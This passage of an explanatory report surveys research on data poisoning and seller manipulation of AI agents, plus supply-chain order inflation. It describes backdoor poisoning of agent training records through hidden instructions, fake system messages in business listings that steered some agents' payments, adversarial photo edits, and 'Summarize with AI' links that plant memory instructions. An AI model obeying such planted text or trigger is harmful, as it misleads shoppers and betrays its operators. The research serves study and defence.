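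Someone with no access to an agent's training records can still poison them. Developers often have a stronger agent carry out tasks and then train a cheaper one on records of what it did. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in a tool and in web pages that the stronger agent used. When it followed them, its actions entered the training records. The cheaper shop agent then followed the same hidden instructions in all of its tasks, compared with 17% without that training. For the web agent, the figures were 92% and 41%. A software vendor or website owner could use this method to turn a prompt injection, which normally affects one task, into a lasting change in an agent's behaviour.

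The experiment with the clearest commercial use worked less well. Boisvert and colleagues trained an agent to visit a website chosen by the attacker when it saw the trigger. The agent did so 69% of the time but completed only 5% of its tasks, a failure rate that an operator would quickly notice.

### Several suppliers and user feedback

A developer may get example answers from one supplier and preference data from another. Sanderson and colleagues asked what happens if the same person poisons both sets with the same trigger. They poisoned the preference data by reversing the recorded choice between two answers whenever the trigger appeared.

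When the developer adjusted the chatbot directly from these choices, reversing 2% of them was enough by itself to make the behaviour fully reliable in a small model. If about 22 of the 4,500 refusals in the example answers were already poisoned, reversing 1% or less of the choices made the behaviour nearly as reliable.

Many developers instead train a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices to score answers, and then train the chatbot to get high scores. With this method, reversing even 5% of the choices had little effect on its own. The behaviour emerged only when the example answers were poisoned too. A developer who tested each supplier's data separately could have concluded that both sets were safe.

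The usual formula for a reward model shows how a small group of users might influence it. The model chooses scores r so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose 100 users compare an honest answer about cordless drills with one that recommends a particular brand, and 60 choose the honest answer. The formula puts the honest answer 0.41 points ahead. If the brand's employees add 30 votes for the other answer, that answer leads by 70 votes to 60, or 0.15 points. On a question with only ten genuine votes, split six to four, three extra votes would have the same effect. The number of extra votes needed depends more on how many genuine votes that question has than on the size of the whole collection, although a real reward model would also learn from similar questions.

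Users who tried the thumbs-up scheme described in *AI Integrity* would have less control than Sanderson and colleagues, who edited the preference data directly. The developer decides which ratings to use and how much weight to give them, so the experiment does not show how many coordinated users the scheme would need.

### Degrading synthetic data before delivery

A supplier may also profit from handing over poor data. Companies that cannot share confidential records sometimes share *synthetic data*, which a program generates to resemble the originals. *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the owner of the records, or a firm hired to generate the synthetic data, deliberately makes that data worse. The study used tables of data, such as incomes and bank loans, not text for language models.

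In one test, the researchers reversed some of the yes-or-no labels in the real records before generating the synthetic ones. They trained classifiers on the synthetic data and tested them on real data. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of a simple neural network by about 3%, reversing 30% lowered it by about 4%, and reversing 50% lowered it by 44%. Labels carry no information when half of them are wrong at random, but a classifier can still find the pattern as long as most are right.

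The generating firm could also charge for the full job but do less of the work, which would save it most of the computing cost. Liu and colleagues trained the generator for 10 rounds instead of 100, and separately replaced it with a much simpler one. Both shortcuts reduced quality only modestly, so they were harder to notice than crude changes such as doubling every number.

The recipient has little chance of catching either kind of tampering, because synthetic data is used when the originals are confidential, so the recipient can't compare the two. Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who wants the synthetic data to differ from the real data as much as possible. A company that has to share data with a competitor might want this too, but it would probably choose a smaller change that the competitor could mistake for ordinary imperfection.

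## Experiments on sellers' influence over AI shopping and search

A seller can influence an AI assistant without changing its training data, because the assistant reads the seller's text every time it answers a shopper. Dishonest text is input manipulation rather than data poisoning, but researchers often find it hard to separate from honest text, which is ordinary salesmanship.

### From the listing to the recommendation

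*E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping assistant as working in two stages. A fast search system first picks a shortlist for the shopper's request from a catalogue that may hold millions of products. A language model then reads the request and the shortlisted listings, ranks them and writes an answer, which often includes a ranked list.

In one test request, a shopper wants a solid toaster that won't throw the toast onto the floor. The shortlist includes toasters from DeLonghi, T-fal, Smeg and Dualit. Each seller writes the title, feature list and description and supplies the photographs, but cannot know the shopper's request in advance. The platform sets the assistant's instructions and the order in which it reads the listings. An assistant that searches the web works in much the same way, but its shortlist consists of web pages, so a seller can also try to influence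 it through articles on other sites.

A listing has to reach the shortlist before its wording can affect its ranking. Getting there is easier when few other pages cover the subject, which may be why the invented ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists reached chatbots within a day. Most of the experiments below start from a fixed shortlist, so they measure how far a product moves within the list, not how it gets there.

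### What a sales claim is worth

The simplest test gives an assistant two equally good products, adds a sales claim to one of them and counts how often the assistant chooses it. But once two claims both win nearly every time, the count cannot show which is stronger. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, solve this by making the product with the claim more expensive until the assistant chooses it only half the time. If S(g) is the share of choices it wins when it costs g per cent more than its rival, then

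price-equivalent = the smallest g at which S(g) ≤ ½

One of their product pairs consists of two over-ear, noise-cancelling headphones. Both cost $129.99, run for up to 30 hours and have 4.4 stars from 4,400 ratings. One description ends with "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." The researchers ask the assistant which one it recommends. They then raise the price of the headphones with the claim in steps of $2.60, up to $163.79, which is 26% more than the rival's price.

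For these headphones, the price-equivalent was 10.0% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the seller could charge about $143 before the assistant recommended the identical rival half the time. The researchers tested premiums of 8% and 12% but nothing in between, so they estimated the figure by drawing a straight line between the two results. For example, if GPT-4o had chosen the more expensive pair in 18 of 24 trials at 8% and 6 of 24 at 12%, the line would show it choosing that pair half the time at a 10% premium.

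The experiment included 24 trials at each price. The claim appeared equally often on each product, and each product came first equally often, so a tendency to pick the first option could not be mistaken for an effect of the claim. The claim's price-equivalent was 12.9% across six pairs of headphones pooled together, and ranged from 10.0% to more than 26% for individual pairs.

The study included 113,472 trials on seven models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon's Nova Micro, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The table shows the main results for GPT-4o.

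| Sentence in the listing | Wins at equal price (headphones) | Price-equivalent, headphones | Price-equivalent, coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 67% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| "#1" best-selling model, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Recommended by audio (or coffee) experts | 100% | 19.8% | 21.6% |
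| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Serial number printed on the housing | 99% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it (rival: 1 out of 10 returns it) | 72% | 22.3% | over 26% |

Six of the conditions tested on headphones won at least 95% of choices at equal price, but their price-equivalents (the price differences they could offset) ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. In a test at equal prices, a printed serial number would appear about as persuasive as 10,000 customers. A low-stock warning would appear more persuasive than the claim that most buyers keep the product, although that claim can offset a price difference about fourteen times as large.

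The results varied widely between models. The claim of 10,000 customers had an effect of 13.4% on Llama 3.3 70B but only 1.8% on Claude Sonnet. GPT-4o favoured the product with the low-stock warning, but Claude Sonnet chose it only 19% of the time.

A high price-equivalent can also mean that a model hardly notices prices. In the simplest version of the theory, a claim adds a pull δ and each percentage point of extra price takes away λ, so the two balance at

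g = δ / λ

If claims influence two models equally but one is half as sensitive to price, its price-equivalent will therefore be twice as large. Nova Micro kept choosing products with the strongest claims even at more than double the price. But when two products were identical and had no claims, it chose the one priced 10% higher 44% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. Llama 3.1 8B picked whichever product came first in about 97% of trials, so its results are almost useless for measuring the effect of claims.

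Between identical products, being listed first was also equivalent to a 1.0% price advantage with GPT-4o and a 14.0% advantage with GPT-4o mini. The platform controls which product is listed first and could presumably sell that position.

Sellers could use the same method to choose their claims. For each of five headphones, Buecheler and colleagues tested nine claims on GPT-4o, picked the one with the highest price-equivalent and measured it again. In the second measurement, it was worth 13.3 percentage points more than the average of the nine. When they combined different kinds of claims, the total effect was roughly the sum of the separate effects, though six pairs of claims are too few to rule out moderate interactions.

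The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking. Across four rewordings of the question to GPT-4o, the value of the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10.2% to 17.7%. For Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, the same claim was worth 2.0% in an ordinary prompt and 10.8% when the product details were given as structured data. Real shoppers also rarely choose between two products whose descriptions differ by a single sentence, and a claim that decides between otherwise equal products may matter little when one product is clearly better.

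### Information, wording and falsehood

A price-equivalent can combine the effects of useful information and wording. If 10,000 people really bought the headphones, that is some evidence of quality, and an assistant that ignored it would serve the shopper worse. Nobody knows how much this evidence should count, so 12.9% is not obviously too high or too low. Buecheler and colleagues treat the claims they test as true and do not assume that the influence they measure is irrational.

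Some comparisons stated the same fact in two ways to isolate the effect of wording. GPT-4o showed no preference between "25% of shoppers" and "1 in 4 shoppers", or between a rating of 4.8 out of 5 and one of 9.6 out of 10. But it would pay a premium of 22.3% of the price for headphones described as kept by nine out of ten buyers rather than returned by one out of ten. The premium was 7.6% for Claude Sonnet and zero for Llama 3.3 70B.

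Honest rewording has a smaller effect. Twelve truthful versions of one full description, each including the claims about sales and low stock, had price-equivalents between 2.3% and 8.0%.

GPT-4o also distinguished relevant endorsements from irrelevant ones. A recommendation from coffee experts was worth 21.6% on a coffee machine, and one from audio experts only 1.9%. This is sensible if the endorsement is real, but the model received only the sentence, so a false endorsement with the same words would have had the same effect. In that sense a sales claim is cheap talk, like the buyer's forecast in the forecast-sharing game.

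### Rewriting a listing to move up the ranking

Bagga and colleagues tested whether sellers can raise a listing's rank by rewriting it without inventing facts. They turned posts from a Reddit forum about durable goods into 13,746 shopping requests and matched each with ten Amazon listings. For 2,000 of the requests, they rewrote one randomly chosen listing and measured how many places it moved. Five models ranked the listings: Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

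When given a one-sentence instruction to improve the listing's rank, GPT-5 and Claude each wrote versions that rose by a little over half a place on average, while GPT-4o mini's versions fell by about a third of a place. Listings that GPT-4.1 wrote in the style of a traditional advertisement fell by between 1.2 and 2.3 places, depending on the model that ranked them. Short stories about the product lowered its rank by more than four places.

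GPT-4.1 then revised the writing instructions repeatedly in light of the results. The fifteen starting instructions were very different, but their revisions converged on similar advice to keep the facts, match the words shoppers are likely to use and make the text easy to scan. The revised instructions beat the originals in 63 of 75 combinations of instruction and ranking model, but much of that improvement came from repairing bad instructions. Compared with the sellers' original text, the best revised instruction gained only 0.11 places when GPT-5 did the ranking and 0.67 places when Llama did. Using a better model to write the listing mattered at least as much as finding better instructions.

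Openly manipulative text, such as fake awards and hidden commands, did poorly with the newer models. The ranking prompt included an instruction to demote misleading listings and name them, and GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of the attacks. DeepSeek, Llama and Gemini were more lenient. Text written from one set of instructions, which called for extreme superlatives and guarantees, lowered a listing by 4.14 places with GPT-5. After the instructions were revised six times to avoid flagging, the resulting text raised the listing by 0.52 places, but by then they called for a neutral tone and no exaggeration.

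Bagga and colleagues conclude that, under this simple defence, sellers gain rank by improving their content rather than by manipulation. This holds better for style than for facts, because a ranking model can detect a wild guarantee but can't verify from a listing that a battery lasts 30 hours.

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 ways of improving a product's rank, from ordinary rewriting to strings of characters calculated from the ranking model's parameters. They applied the methods to 729 items, mostly products, in lists of seven to ten. To compare lists of different lengths, they divided the number of places gained by the largest possible gain:

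(rank before − rank after) / (length of list − 1)

The best method scored 0.179, equivalent to a rise of about 1.6 places in a list of ten, and moved 24% of items to first place. It uses one language model to propose sentences, tests them on the ranking model, keeps the best five and builds on them for up to five rounds. A broad rewrite by GPT-4o mini, which had no access to the ranking model, scored 0.125 and moved 22% of items to first place. The methods that used the ranking model's parameters scored no more than 0.031, because the attacker did not know the exact prompt in which the text would appear.

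An ordinary seller who asks a chatbot for a rewrite can therefore do better than an intruder who has a copy of the ranking model but not its prompt. But these results come from older or smaller models, and the benchmark includes no current leading model. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, and no method scored above 0.099 on GPT-4o mini.

Reported gains also depend heavily on the test. Nimase and colleagues scored one method's finished texts first with that method's own program and then with their own, and the average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05. The two programs differed in their prompts, in how they formatted the list and in whether they shuffled the products, so comparing the gains in *GEO-BENCH* directly with those in *E-GEO* would be unwise.

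Some of the gains seem to come from wording that adds little relevant information. Rewrites that added quotations, statistics or citations raised items' rank with all four language models. With a more specialised ranking model, which scores how well each item matches the request, the same rewrites left the rank unchanged or lowered it. The study did not use human judges, who would be needed to settle whether the additions helped shoppers.

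### Better photographs and altered photographs

Many assistants can also look at product photographs. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to make pictures of products, houses, job candidates and hotels more attractive while keeping the main subject the same. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A single edit, made with a general instruction to make the picture more appealing, raised the chance that a model would choose the edited picture by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points on average.

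Further rounds of editing often added another 10 to 30 points. In each round, a model compared versions and explained its choice, which the researchers used to guide the next edit. The edits placed products in lifestyle scenes with people using them. They also showed houses at twilight with lush gardens, and gave hotels plants, warm light and more luxurious furniture.

The edits influenced people as well as models. In an online experiment with 154 participants, people chose the final edited versions in 62% to 68% of comparisons and the originals in about 30%. Good lighting is a normal part of selling, but a hotel that edits furniture it doesn't own into a photo is making a false claim. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that some of their edits changed minor amenities, which could reasonably affect a shopper's choice.

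The price method has not yet worked for photographs. When Buecheler and colleagues showed a model both products in one screenshot, it always chose the first when their prices were equal, which hid any effect of the photographs.

Another kind of attack makes changes to a photograph that a person would barely notice but that affect how a model interprets it. Image-recognition models represent a picture's content as a long list of numbers. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) adjusted the pixels in a photograph of a $50 watch in small steps until several public models gave it nearly the same numbers as a $10,000 Rolex. In most of their experiments, each colour value in a pixel could change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

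They then showed the cheap watch beside a $440 Casio G-Shock. All the models they tested recommended the Casio before the change and the cheap watch after it. The study covered six recent models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had no access to the inner workings of these commercial systems, but changes calculated on public models also worked on them.

The method can also damage a rival, though a seller would first need a way to replace the rival's photograph. Six models chose an Apple Watch over a cheaper Samsung watch, but most switched after the researchers altered the Apple picture to resemble a toy made of sweets.

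The shopper still sees an ordinary watch in the altered photograph, so the alteration, unlike a flattering photograph, gives the shopper no information, true or false. The shopping tests demonstrated the trick on only a handful of pictures, so they do not show how often it would work across a catalogue. It works less well on pictures with prominent text, such as those of medicine boxes. A long answer from the AI may also reveal the trick. In one test, xAI's Grok recommended worn-out, unbranded shoes and called them Air Jordans.

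### A simulated market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a market in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. Its success depended on the formula

utility = value × fit − price

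where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas and live music, and values the combination at $22. An $11 plate at a restaurant with music gives a utility of $11. The same plate without music gives a loss of $11.

The experiments tested the effect of adding manipulative text to a business's description. Some versions claimed false awards or invented satisfied customers, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Two more contained prompt injections, such as a fake system message ordering agents to choose that business.

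The manipulations had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger prompt injection. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injections often diverted every payment to the manipulative seller, and false claims about awards or customer numbers could also help that seller.

This is consistent with the price experiment, although the two may seem to conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose headphones with an expert recommendation 75% of the time at equal price, but a price difference of only 1.6% was enough to offset the recommendation. A model this sensitive to price can be easy to sway when options are otherwise equal but hard to sway in a market where businesses differ in price and services.

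Replying quickly gave sellers a much more reliable advantage. Agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of business, and almost never accepted the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to manipulate with text, accepted the first offer every time in some conditions. A restaurant with a fast reply system could beat a better or cheaper one without making false claims.

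### When every seller manipulates

Most of these experiments change one seller's content and leave the other sellers' content the same. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) instead varied how many of four competing products had manipulative text on their web pages, and asked the live search assistants Bing and Perplexity to recommend one. A seller could gain by adding such text, but as more sellers did so, the assistants recommended all the products less often.

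Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose two sellers compete for 100 shoppers, with the following invented numbers of recommendations.

| | Seller B is honest | Seller B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Seller A is honest | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets 10, B gets 60 |
| Seller A manipulates | A gets 60, B gets 10 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

Manipulating takes A from 40 to 60 if B is honest and from 10 to 20 if B manipulates too, so A gains either way, and the same is true for B. But when both manipulate, each gets 20 instead of 40, and 60 shoppers receive no recommendation for either product.

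Sellers who compete repeatedly might restrain themselves. If each of two sellers stays honest until the other cheats, then manipulates every month after that, a seller who cheats gains 20 recommendations this month and loses 20 in every later month. Cheating therefore brings no net gain if the seller values a recommendation next month at least half as much as one today. This depends on sellers noticing who cheated, which is harder in a market with thousands of sellers than in one with two.

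*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) analyses such a repeated game and finds that capping the success rate of attacks does little to reduce the incentive to manipulate. An attack that works half as often may still be worth trying if it costs almost nothing. The paper suggests making manipulation more expensive and rewarding sellers with a long record of honesty.

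Honest rewriting can also turn into a race among sellers. If all ten sellers in a ten-item ranking rewrite their descriptions, each has paid for the work but their average gain in rank is zero, because one listing can rise only if another falls. Shoppers may still benefit if the new descriptions tell them more about the products. Bagga and colleagues rewrote only one listing at a time and left open whether widespread rewriting would make listings more or less informative.

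## Company records of inflated forecasts and orders

Researchers use company records of real purchases, some worth millions of dollars each, to study forecast inflation outside the laboratory. They also use them to study *ration gaming*, in which buyers order more than they need, or order earlier, because they expect a supplier will have to share out scarce stock.

### How a shortage inflates orders

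Suppose a supplier has 160 units and two customers need 100 each. The supplier divides the stock in proportion to their orders.

| A orders | B orders | A receives | B receives | Demand the supplier sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 200 |
| 150 | 100 | 96 | 64 | 250 |
| 150 | 150 | 80 | 80 | 300 |

A gains 16 units at B's expense by ordering 150. Once B does the same, each gets 80 units again, but neither can safely return to an honest order because it would then get only 64. If the supplier believes the orders and builds capacity for 300 units, a third of it will stand idle when the shortage ends.

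Orders can also rise above 150. If B orders 100 units, A has to order 167 to receive its full 100. B would then have to order 278 to receive 100, and the orders would keep growing until one of them began to worry about having to pay for everything it had ordered.

Sanabria (2026), in *Supply Chain Networks*, proved that this kind of exaggeration redistributes deliveries across a network of firms without lowering the total. It can also spread the shortage, because in the model a firm that inflates its orders does so with all its suppliers. For example, a phone maker that exaggerates its production plan to get more memory chips would also order too many screens. The screen maker may then run short and ration customers that don't use memory chips.

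### The bullwhip effect

Babies use nappies at a steady rate, but Procter & Gamble found that distributors' orders for Pampers varied surprisingly widely, and that its own orders to suppliers varied even more. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) traces this growth in order swings along a supply chain to four causes: firms update their forecasts from their customers' orders, order in batches, stock up when prices are low, and exaggerate their orders when they expect a shortage.

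The first cause operates even when everyone reports honestly. Suppose a shop sells 100 units a week and keeps two weeks' expected sales in stock. One week it sells 120. If it moves its forecast 30% of the way towards the new figure, its forecast rises by 6 and its target stock by 12, so it orders 132. A wholesaler that follows the same rule treats 132 as its demand and orders 151. An increase of 20 in sales has raised the shop's order by 32 and the wholesaler's by 51.

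The usual measure, given in *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), is

bullwhip ratio = variance of orders / variance of demand

A ratio above 1 means that orders vary more than demand. According to the same review, this seems almost inevitable for single products, but Sanabria cites a 2007 study that rarely found it in whole industries. A high ratio is therefore poor evidence of gaming.

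Lee and colleagues' best-known examples of gaming are similarly weak evidence because the companies could not tell which orders were real. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, orders surged, and managers could not separate the real ones from the rest. Many resellers cancelled when the rationing ended, and the company lost millions of dollars on excess stock and unnecessary capacity. IBM had the same difficulty with a popular home computer in 1994. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) reviewed these and similar cases and concluded that nobody had produced hard evidence of ration gaming in a real supply chain.

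### Runs on a supermarket warehouse

Bray and colleagues looked for that evidence in the records of a large Chinese supermarket chain. From April 2011 to the end of 2014, the records cover 73 stores and the Shanghai distribution centre that supplied them. They include 3,251 products, counting the same item in two stores as two products.

The warehouse filled orders first come, first served, and nearly always in full or not at all. A store that inflated its order might receive everything it asked for, so it had no reason to exaggerate, but it did have a reason to order before other stores used up the warehouse's stock. Bray and colleagues compare the result to a run on a bank.

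When the warehouse's stock of an item was in its lowest tenth, the warehouse filled only 36% of orders, compared with 95% at other times. The chance that a store would order the item on a given day also rose, from 9.6% to 12.8%. The pattern appeared in 60 of the 61 stores with enough data to check.

A heatwave could produce the same pattern without any inflated orders, because it would empty the warehouse of soft drinks and make stores order more of them. To rule this out, the researchers compared days on which a store had similar stock, sales, prices and discounts, but the warehouse had different amounts left. They included the following week's sales as a stand-in for what staff might have expected to sell. With all 16 combinations of these controls they tried, stores ordered more often when the warehouse was nearly empty. The effect was largest for the items that the warehouse rationed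 most.

Two store managers confirmed the explanation in interviews, and neither was embarrassed about it. They saw securing supplies as part of their job and thought it would be negligent not to watch the warehouse's stock.

To find out how much these runs added to the bullwhip effect, Bray and colleagues estimated what deliveries, spare stock and missed sales cost the stores. They then simulated stores that had the same costs but could not see the warehouse's stock and assumed that the warehouse always filled its average share of orders. The real bullwhip measures were 6% to 19% higher than the simulated ones. The increase was smallest for shipments to individual stores and largest for all stores' combined orders of an item, because the stores reacted to the same low stock at the same time.

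Most of the bullwhip effect came from ordering in batches rather than from manipulation. The standard deviation of a typical product's shipments was 4.6 times that of its sales, mainly because stores sold milkshakes one or two at a time and ordered them by the case. *A Critical Note on "Information Distortion in a Supply Chain"* (Ma and Huo, 2025) disputes the original proof that batching always amplifies swings, but batching clearly did so in these stores.

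Employees of a single company caused the runs by competing with each other for its stock. The bonuses of the staff who placed orders depended partly on their category's sales and on how rarely it ran out, so they benefited from keeping their own shelves full even if that left another store's shelves empty.

They were also overriding a program that recommended an order for every product each morning, based on ten variables such as average sales over the previous 35 days. The program did not use the warehouse's stock, but staff could see it on the same screen, and they changed about 10% of the recommendations. The runs therefore probably came from those changes. Staff altered the program's output rather than its input, but a warehouse that forecast demand from store orders would be using the altered numbers as data.

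Bray and colleagues suggest hiding the warehouse's stock from the stores, which seems to contradict Lee and colleagues' advice to calm customers by sharing stock and capacity information. Both could be right, because customers who fear an imaginary shortage will relax when they see a full warehouse, while those who see an almost empty one have good reason to order quickly. Lee and colleagues themselves say that sharing information is not enough when the shortage is real.

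### Forecasts for chip-making machines

The supermarket records contain orders but no forecasts. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) covers both, for one of the largest chip manufacturers and 78 firms that built its production machines. The machines cost about $1.4 million each on average, and each had only one supplier.

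The manufacturer forecast which machines it would need two years or more ahead by placing "soft orders", which it could change or cancel. It usually placed a firm order only three to six months before delivery. Because building a machine took longer than that, a supplier had to start work on a soft order to deliver on time. A late machine could leave others idle, so the manufacturer had a reason to forecast more machines than it needed.

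Between September 1999 and July 2001 it placed 3,031 soft orders and turned 53.2% of them into firm ones. Terwiesch and colleagues measured two kinds of unreliability:

- *Inflation* was the number of soft orders the manufacturer had cancelled with a supplier in the past three months, divided by all its orders with that supplier.
- *Volatility* was the total movement of a requested delivery date. An order that moved from May to March and then to June scored two months plus three, or five. The average was 3.76 months.

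Changed order dates and cancellations were both associated with slower delivery. Each month by which the manufacturer moved an order's date added about a quarter of a month to the delivery time. When the industry was busy, the estimated delay rose from 19.5 days for a buyer that had cancelled nothing to 91.2 days for one that had cancelled 45% of its orders, or about 1.6 days per percentage point. In a slack market it rose only from 7.6 days to 14.1, presumably because suppliers had fewer other customers to serve first.

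The manufacturer in turn cancelled more orders with suppliers that had delivered late. Terwiesch and colleagues say that a week's lateness raised the chance of cancellation by 19 percentage points, but they seem to have misread their logistic regression, in which a coefficient of 0.19 means a rise of at most about 5 points.

Calling a forecast "inflated" also assumes a motive. A manufacturer that cancelled an order may have been bluffing, or it may have needed the machine until chip sales fell or its existing machines improved. The study period extended into the chip industry's slump of 2001, when honest buyers had to cancel too. Terwiesch and colleagues acknowledge that a supplier could never verify whether a forecast had been inflated. The records don't show how many of the machines the manufacturer forecast but didn't buy it had expected to buy.

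### Punishment as a check

Expecting slow delivery can give a buyer good reason to forecast carefully, even if nobody could prove that it lied. Industry observers told the researchers that each hour's delay in installing a plant's capacity cost more than $100,000. If a late machine held up the whole plant, the 1.6 days of delay associated with each extra percentage point of cancellations would cost nearly $4 million.

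Retaliation is a threat only if both sides expect to deal with each other again, as in the repeated game between rival sellers. Ren (2003), in *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain*, found that honest forecasting is more likely to last when the industry is stable, when firms value the relationship and when over-forecasting is fairly easy to detect. The chip equipment industry met the condition of valued relationships better than the other two.

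A supplier that punishes cancellations with late delivery also hurts honest buyers who cancelled because of bad luck, and the delay can give buyers a reason to inflate their next forecast. Late delivery may also be caution rather than punishment, since a supplier that has seen half its soft orders cancelled has good reason to wait for a firm one. In *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Cohen, Ho and colleagues estimated that suppliers behaved as if, compared with a delay, a cancellation cost them about twice as much and holding stock about three times as much. Suppliers weighing costs this way would start work late even if they had no wish to punish the buyer.

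The manufacturer eventually began giving its forecasts as ranges, such as "between 5 and 10 tools this year". A range lets an honest buyer admit uncertainty without revising its forecast every month, so revisions should look less like a sign of unreliability. A buyer can still give a range that is too high.

### Double ordering since 2020

A customer can also place the same order with several suppliers, buy from whichever delivers first and cancel the rest. Lee and colleagues describe this during the memory chip shortages of the 1980s, and many people believed it was happening again in the chip shortage of 2021. Gad Allon wrote in *Ration(alizing) the Chip Shortage* that everyone was exaggerating their orders. Quartz's *Double ordering could cause the next supply chain glut* quotes the finance chief of Altra, a maker of industrial parts, as saying that customers "doubled-, tripled-up on orders"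 because of long delivery times. The head of Siltronic, which supplies the chip industry, thought it likely that customers were ordering more than they needed.

These are informed opinions rather than measurements, and each company saw only its own order book. Part of the surge reflected real demand. The US Commerce Department surveyed more than 150 companies and found that demand for chips was at least 20% higher in 2021 than in 2019 (Fortune, 2022), though that figure could include double orders if companies counted orders as demand. Some of the stockpiling was also unrelated to rationing. Allon's article mentions a maker of phones and network equipment that hoarded parts to survive US sanctions.

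Exaggeration may grow along the supply chain. The National (2022) describes a manufacturer that orders too much, a distributor that adds to the order before passing it on, and further suppliers that do the same. If each of four firms added 20%, an order for 100 units would reach the last supplier as an order for 207. That supplier is often a small firm and the least able to find out what the final customer wanted.

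The memory chip shortage of 2026 has brought back the problem of inflated orders. KrASIA's *Rampant AI demand throws the memory chip market into turmoil* quotes an executive at a component supplier who said that Nvidia's orders had about doubled from 2025, then discussed what would happen "if the numbers are real". Memory makers have reason to be careful. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron team up to block memory hoarding* (2026) reports that Samsung and SK hynix cut production when orders weakened before, and that the cuts continued through 2023.

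This time the three largest makers are asking buyers to name their end customers and the volumes those customers have ordered, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026). A chip maker could then notice two buyers claiming the same end customer's order, but it would be less likely to notice that the end customer had exaggerated its order.

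### Making an exaggerated order expensive

A supplier can remove customers' reason to exaggerate by allocating scarce stock by past sales. In the example, if A and B bought equal amounts last year, each gets 80 units whatever it orders now. General Motors has long done this, according to Lee and colleagues. But a fast-growing customer gets too little, and customers who expect a shortage may buy more beforehand to improve their record.

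Another option is to hold customers to their orders. Suppose A makes $30 on each unit it sells and would lose $40 on each surplus unit. If it orders 150 while B orders 100, it gains 16 units, worth $480, provided the shortage lasts. If the shortage ends before delivery and A has to take the full order, it is stuck with 50 surplus units and loses $2,000. With p as the chance that the shortage ends in time, exaggeration pays only if

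480 × (1 − p) > 2,000 × p

which means that p must be below about 19%. If A can cancel for free, exaggeration pays whenever there is any chance that the shortage will last.

Memory makers are moving to binding multi-year agreements. Samsung is shifting 60% to 70% of its memory capacity into them (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*), and they typically last three to five years (Han, 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*). The length matters because a customer who is sure of a shortage risks little by placing a binding order for next month. The head of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group does not expect supply and demand to balance before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Most agreements signed in 2026 should still be in force then, so a customer who exaggerates now may have to pay for chips it no longer needs.

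Binding agreements will also change how phantom demand appears in company records. After earlier shortages, it appeared in chip makers' order books as a wave of cancellations. Customers who cannot cancel would have to store or resell the surplus, so the best evidence of exaggeration in 2026 may be in their inventories.

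## Promotional manipulation observed on the live web

Sellers who want to influence an AI assistant have to put their links, articles and price lists where the assistant will read them, so outsiders can see them too. Finding out how often this material influences the assistant is harder, because its answers vary from day to day and from user to user.

### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

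Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which is an ordinary link to an assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot. The link's web address contains a request after the characters "?q=". When a reader clicks the button, the assistant opens with the request already filled in and acts on it.

The website's owner writes the request and can ask for more than a summary. In one request that Microsoft found (names removed), the owner asked the assistant to summarise a post and remember the blog as "the go-to source for Crypto and Finance related topics". If the assistant has a memory, it may save the instruction as if the reader had given it.

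When the same reader asks for investment advice weeks later, the assistant may cite the blog first or give its claims more weight. Microsoft warns that this trust could extend to comments left on the site by strangers. But the assistant may not save the note, or may save it and never use it.

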